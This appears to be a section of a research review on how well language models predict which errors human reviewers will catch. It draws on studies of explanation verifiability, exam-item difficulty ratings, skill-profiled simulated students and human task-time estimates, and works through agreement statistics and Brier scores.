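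## How well models predict what people can check

No published study appears to have asked a model for the probability that human reviewers would catch specific errors and then scored its predictions against real reviews. Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people caught known defects in code, but they didn't ask a model to predict the results. Such a test may exist under another name, because exam designers, psychologists and software engineers describe similar problems in different terms. Without such a test, nobody can say what Brier score a current model would get, or whether it would predict more accurately than simply using the overall catch rate for every error.

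The available evidence is indirect. In some studies, models and people judged the same answers. In others, models rated the difficulty of exam questions or estimated how long a task would take a person.

### Whether an explanation exposes an error

Zhu and colleagues use "error verifiability" to describe how well an explanation helps a rater judge an answer. This differs from a verifiability prediction, which is a forecast of what reviewers can check. A model could write explanations that expose its errors without being able to predict that people will notice those errors.

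To measure error verifiability, they collect one verdict on the bare answer and another on the answer with its explanation. They then sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater accepted the bare answer. Within each cell they calculate the share of correct verdicts once the rater sees the explanation, and the balanced score is the average of the four shares:

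$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}})$$

The table shows these shares for two models on grade-school mathematics problems, with three small AI models as raters. Tulu 3.1 is a small open model that got 88% of the problems right. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger and got 96% right.

| Cell | Answer | Verdict on the bare answer | Tulu 3.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
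|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | Wrong | Accepted | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| TN | Wrong | Rejected | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| FN | Right | Rejected | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| TP | Right | Accepted | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| **Balanced score** | | | **0.79** | **0.57** |

A rater who accepts every answer scores 0 on wrong answers and 1 on right ones, for a balanced score of 0.5, however accurate the model is. A tester can't convert the balanced score into a catch rate, because a catch rate would use only the two wrong-answer rows and weight each by its number of answers.

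### Whether stronger models make less detectable errors

On these figures, the raters rarely caught DeepSeek-V3's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues likewise found in most of their comparisons that the more accurate models had lower balanced scores, and that the difference came mainly from wrong answers.

This result doesn't show that people would miss these errors too. The raters were AI models, and they may have lacked the knowledge to reject a stronger model's answer. Stronger models also tend to fail on harder questions, where wrong answers are difficult to spot whatever the explanation. And the raters could reason before judging a bare answer but had to judge an answer with an explanation immediately, so the explanation wasn't the only thing that changed.

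The numbers for the strongest models are also based on few mistakes. Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each benchmark, so a model with 96% accuracy gives only about eight wrong answers to divide between two cells. Even Tulu's top-row score is unstable, at 0.66, 0.51 and 0.42 in three separate analyses on the same benchmark. This spread is wider than the fall from 0.72 to 0.60 that followed preference training in the same model family. On competition mathematics, preference training lowered the figure only from 0.63 to 0.60.

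The pattern is more convincing on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, because the strong models made more mistakes there. DeepSeek-V3 got 83% right. When raters saw its explanations, they rejected 5% of the wrong answers they had accepted without an explanation and 28% of those they had rejected without one. For the three small models, these figures were 32–48% and 66–84%. But Llama 4 Maverick is a clear exception on competition mathematics, where it answered 90% correctly and had the highest balanced score of all seven models.

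Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model can anticipate its readers' mistakes. They ranked a model's answers by its confidence and had the least confident ones rewritten to sound uncertain, varying the share from none to all. If the low-confidence answers had been the ones that misled raters, hedging only some answers should have worked best. In most cases the best share was at or near none or all, and the gain was typically below 0.02. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to where readers needed a warning, at least for three small models and AI readers. On mathematics problems, explanations became easier to judge when a model compared several attempts at the same question and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.08.

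### How closely AI raters matched students

In a smaller check of the method, 19 university students judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw eight bare answers and eight answers with explanations, had three to four minutes for each, and couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator. The three AI raters judged all 40 answers, and Zhu and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the raters' verdicts agreed with the students'.

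| AI raters' task | AI accuracy | Student accuracy | Kappa | Kappa if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer, immediate verdict | 55% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Bare answer, after reasoning | 85% | 84% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| With explanation, immediate verdict | 85% | 81% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| With explanation, after reasoning | 91% | 81% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Zhu and colleagues call the agreement high, although researchers usually describe a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 as moderate. The last column raises a more serious problem. If half the answers are wrong, and each rater is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, two raters who make their mistakes independently will have a kappa of

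$$\kappa = (2a - 1)(2b - 1)$$

where a and b are their accuracies. The measured values are close to this formula in three of the four rows. Most of the agreement therefore exists because students and AI raters were both usually right. It doesn't show that they tend to miss the same errors, which is what a tester would need to know before using an AI rater to estimate human catch rates. The exception is the third row, where 0.50 is somewhat above 0.43, but 19 students are too few to make much of the difference.

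Zhu and colleagues chose the 40 answers so that immediate AI verdicts on the bare answers would be wrong about half the time. The students were usually right, so low agreement, such as the 0.07 in the first row, was almost guaranteed.

The paper doesn't report how well the students agreed with one another. If their mistakes were independent, the kappa between students would be about 0.38 for answers with explanations. If the actual kappa is near 0.5, the AI raters matched a student about as well as another student would have, but if it is 0.8, the AI raters were poor substitutes for students. The paper also gives the students' accuracy only for right and wrong answers combined, so it doesn't show what share of the wrong answers they caught.

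### Predicting which questions students find hard

Exam questions are a better test of whether models understand human limits, because hundreds of people have already answered them. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* compared 21 models' difficulty ratings with human results on a US medical licensing exam, the SAT's verbal and mathematics sections, and Cambridge English reading tests. Each model saw the question and its correct answer, which makes the task similar to an informed verifiability prediction. But answering an exam question is a different task from noticing a fault that nobody has pointed out.

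The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The average across all models and exams was 0.28. It was 0.41 for SAT mathematics and only 0.13 for the medical exam, even though more than 300 medical students had answered each question. Newer and more capable models weren't reliably better at predicting difficulty. GPT-5 answered 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 91% for GPT-4.1, but its difficulty ratings correlated with the human results at 0.34 on average, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4.1.

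The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the human results, so the models partly share their mistakes about people, and averaging many models won't remove the shared ones. On SAT mathematics, combining the best models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding weaker ones lowered it. The ratings also clustered at the easy end of the scale, so the models overestimated the students as well as misordering the questions.

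Telling a model to act as a weak student hardly helped. When models answered the questions in that role, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. However, averaging the difficulty ratings from four prompts (no role, weak, average and strong student) raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute this gain to averaging out random variation, because the models showed little sign of simulating different students.

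To make uninformed predictions, a model also has to know which errors it tends to make. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, a model's difficulty ratings barely separated the questions it got wrong from those it got right, with an average AUROC of 0.56 and a high of 0.67 for GPT-5. The researchers describe this as a lack of introspection, but the models had rated difficulty for students, not their own chance of failing. Asking them directly about their own mistakes might have produced better answers.

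### Comparing two questions at a time

Part of the problem may be that a difficulty score is awkward to ask for. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested this by asking six open models to rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, and to pick which of two questions examinees would find harder. It used 667 questions from the same medical licensing exam and 528 from PANCE, the US licensing exam for physician assistants.

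Each question appeared in at least 40 pairs, and the models judged every pair in both orders. Xiong and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these judgments. It gives each question a score, and the log odds of one question being judged harder than another depend on the difference between their scores. For the best model, Gemma 4 31B, comparisons raised the rank correlation with human difficulty from 0.35 to 0.42 on the physicians' exam and from 0.41 to 0.44 on PANCE.

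They also had 13 models answer the questions and recorded the probability each model gave to every option. A question that a model is unsure about may be hard for people too. The table shows how well several combinations of this information ranked questions set aside for testing. Every row except the last also uses simple features such as the question's length.

| Information used | Physicians' exam | PANCE |
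|---|---|---|
| Simple features only | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Difficulty ratings | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Models' own answers | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| All of the above | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5, difficulty ratings alone | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Models have become better at this, since the best system in a 2024 competition on the physicians' exam reached a correlation of only 0.25. Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than those in the student study, matched the full combination with a single rating per question. But the correlations are still moderate, and the 95% confidence interval for the full combination on the physicians' exam (0.31 to 0.55) is too wide to establish a clear improvement over GPT-5's 0.36 in the student study.

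The models ordered two questions more accurately when the questions differed more in difficulty. Gemma 4 picked the harder one in about 64% of all pairs, but in more than 80% of the pairs with the largest gaps. If reviewers catch one planted error 75% of the time and another 8% of the time, as with two of the defects in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, a model is therefore more likely to rank them correctly than if both rates are near 40%.

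Consistent verdicts were not necessarily accurate. On PANCE, Gemma 3 27B gave the same verdict in both orders for 82% of pairs, but was right only 53% of the time. So if a tester asks a model for a catch probability several times and gets the same number, that isn't evidence that the number is right.

A tester could use the same method on errors by asking the model which of two mistakes an analyst is more likely to miss. Xiong and colleagues found that 10 to 15 comparisons per question gave most models about 95% of the performance they reached with 40. At that rate, 40 planted errors would need 200 to 300 comparisons. This would rank the errors without giving probabilities, so the tester would still need human catch rates to turn the ranking into predictions.

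### Simulating people with particular gaps in knowledge

Role-playing may have failed in the student study because "weak student" is such a vague description. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a more specific one in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*. They used 15 fraction-subtraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered, and divided the work of solving them into five skills, such as simplifying a fraction or borrowing from a whole number. Each simulated student had a profile listing which skills they had mastered and which they lacked.

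They ran the test in three ways: without profiles, with each skill present or absent at random, and with the mix of skills estimated from the real students. These are the results for Gemini 3.0 Flash when it could reason before answering:

| Simulated students | Rank correlation with real pass rates | Average error in pass rate | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profiles | 0.33 | 44 points too high | 47 points |
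| Random skills | 0.87 | 16 points too low | 20 points |
| Estimated mix of skills | 0.90 | 5 points too high | 10 points |

Without profiles, the simulated students were too good and too alike. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five distinct sets of answers across 536 simulated students, and almost two-thirds of them got everything right. The real students produced 267 distinct sets, and the model produced 133 when it was given random profiles.

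This is the most encouraging of the exam results but also one of the narrowest, covering 15 problems in a subject that divides neatly into skills. The last row uses an estimate from the same students whose pass rates the models had to predict, so it can't show how well the method would work without human data. The random profiles avoid that problem and still greatly improved the order. The fraction data come from a well-known set long available in statistical software, so the models may have been trained on it. The gain also depended on the model. With Qwen 3.5 27B, the rank correlation was 0.53 without profiles and slightly lower with them.

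For the retailer's memo, a tester could describe analysts who know how the sales database handles returns and others who don't, ask the model how each group would do, and average the answers according to each group's share of the real analysts. This might help with errors people miss because they lack knowledge. It would be less useful for errors they miss because they stop checking early or, like some participants in the coding study, don't recognise what their checks have shown.

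### Estimating how long a task takes people

Further from the question of catches is work on how long people need to complete a task. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, mainly predict these times from a record of which models passed or failed each task. They apply an extended version of the Rasch model to this record to estimate how difficult each task is for models. They then fit a straight line between a task's difficulty for models and the logarithm of the time it takes people:

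$$\log(\text{human time}) = \text{slope} \times \text{difficulty for models} + \text{intercept}$$

On 170 tasks for which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, had already measured or estimated how long people take, the line accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate the human time directly from the task description and some example times. On Cybench, a set of hacking-competition challenges, the estimates ranked the tasks in roughly the right order but were consistently too long. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the estimates covered too narrow a range and didn't separate the longer tasks well. The method based on pass-or-fail records did better on both. On Cybench, 92.3% of its predictions fell between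 half and twice the recorded time, although the test left out challenges that no model had solved.

The time a person needs to complete a task is different from their chance of catching an error in someone else's work, since a reviewer can miss a mistake that takes ten seconds to confirm. The study is still useful because it separates how well models rank tasks from how accurately they estimate overall difficulty. On Cybench, the direct estimates put tasks in a reasonable order but overestimated their difficulty, whereas in the exam ratings models underestimated the difficulty of the questions. A tester therefore can't assume that a model always overestimates people and subtract a fixed amount.

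The success of the pass-or-fail record seems to conflict with *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, where how hard medical questions were for models had a correlation of only 0.13 with how hard they were for people. The range of tasks probably explains much of the difference. METR's tasks run from single steps on a computer to AI research engineering, and models fail many of the longer ones. In the medical exam, about three-quarters of the questions were each solved by more than 90% of the models, and a question that nearly every model gets right provides little information about which people will struggle with it.

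### Using AI reviewers in place of people

Human reviews are expensive, so a tester may be tempted to have AI models do the reviewing and score the predictions against their catches.

The model making the predictions and the AI reviewers may be wrong in the same way about what is easy to check. Suppose a model predicts 0.9 for the coding defect that only 8% of participants fixed, and AI reviewers catch it 90% of the time. The squared gap is zero against the AI reviewers, but about 0.67 against people. Since models agree with one another about difficulty more than they agree with people, testing against AI reviewers could make predictions look accurate when they would mislead the manager who relies on them.

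AI reviewers can still help if the tester relates their results to human results. The method in Liu and colleagues suggests a way: many models of varying ability review all the errors, people review a sample, and the tester fits the relationship between the two sets of results. The tester should then check the fit on other errors that people have reviewed. As with the medical exam, this works only if the AI reviewers miss a reasonable number of the errors. If they catch everything, the tester can't use their results to distinguish errors that people notice at once from errors that most people miss.

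The evidence from Zhu and colleagues doesn't justify skipping the human sample, because their AI raters agreed with students about as well as any raters with the same accuracy would be expected to. A tester should measure agreement on the wrong answers alone and compare how often AI raters and people catch each error.

### Is the order wrong, or only the level?

The results so far fit two explanations of why models' predictions are wrong. Models may represent human limits poorly, and so fail to predict which errors people will miss. Or they may rank difficulty fairly well and mainly estimate its overall level too high or too low, which a tester could correct with some human data.

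There is good evidence that the level is often wrong and that human data can improve it. In the fraction study, using the real students' mix of skills reduced the average error in the pass rate from 16 points to 5. Zhou and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 ranked questions by difficulty well, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its difficulty estimates were far from the true values. Recalibration would correct that kind of error.

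The predicted order is less reliable. Models did well on the fraction problems and reasonably well on hacking challenges that took people very different amounts of time. On medical questions, which vary less and test specialised knowledge, even the best results were below 0.5. Correcting the level of the predictions does not fix a wrong order.

The coding study gives a sense of how much each problem matters. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects, and the standard deviation of the fix probabilities between defects was about 0.19. If a model's predictions have a linear correlation r with the true catch probabilities, and the tester corrects their level and spread perfectly, the expected Brier score is

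$$\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p}) - r^2\,\text{Var}(p_i)$$

The best correlation was roughly 0.45 on the medical questions and about 0.8 on the fraction problems. A model's correlation on code defects can be compared with these results.

| Predictions | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Correlation 0.45, all 0.2 too high | 0.271 |
| Always the overall catch rate | 0.238 |
| Correlation 0.45, level corrected | 0.231 |
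| Correlation 0.8, level corrected | 0.215 |
| The exact catch probabilities | 0.202 |

Correcting the level improves the score in the first row from 0.271 to 0.231, which is most of the possible improvement. But predicting the overall catch rate for every error would already score 0.238. With a correlation of 0.45, the model's predictions for individual errors improve on that by only 0.007, about a fifth of what a perfect predictor would gain. With a correlation of 0.8, they would achieve nearly two-thirds of that gain. The value of a verifiability prediction therefore depends mostly on whether it puts the errors in the right order, and the evidence on order is weaker than the evidence on level.

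Measuring whether a model can predict which errors people will miss takes more data than measuring its average overclaim. With 25 errors and 40 independent reviews of each, a tester could estimate the average overclaim to within about 0.08, if catch probabilities vary as much as they did in the coding study. With the same errors, a measured correlation of 0.45 between predicted and actual catch rates would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.72. A tester could use a study of that size to correct the model's average overclaim, but not to establish whether the model can predict which errors people will miss.
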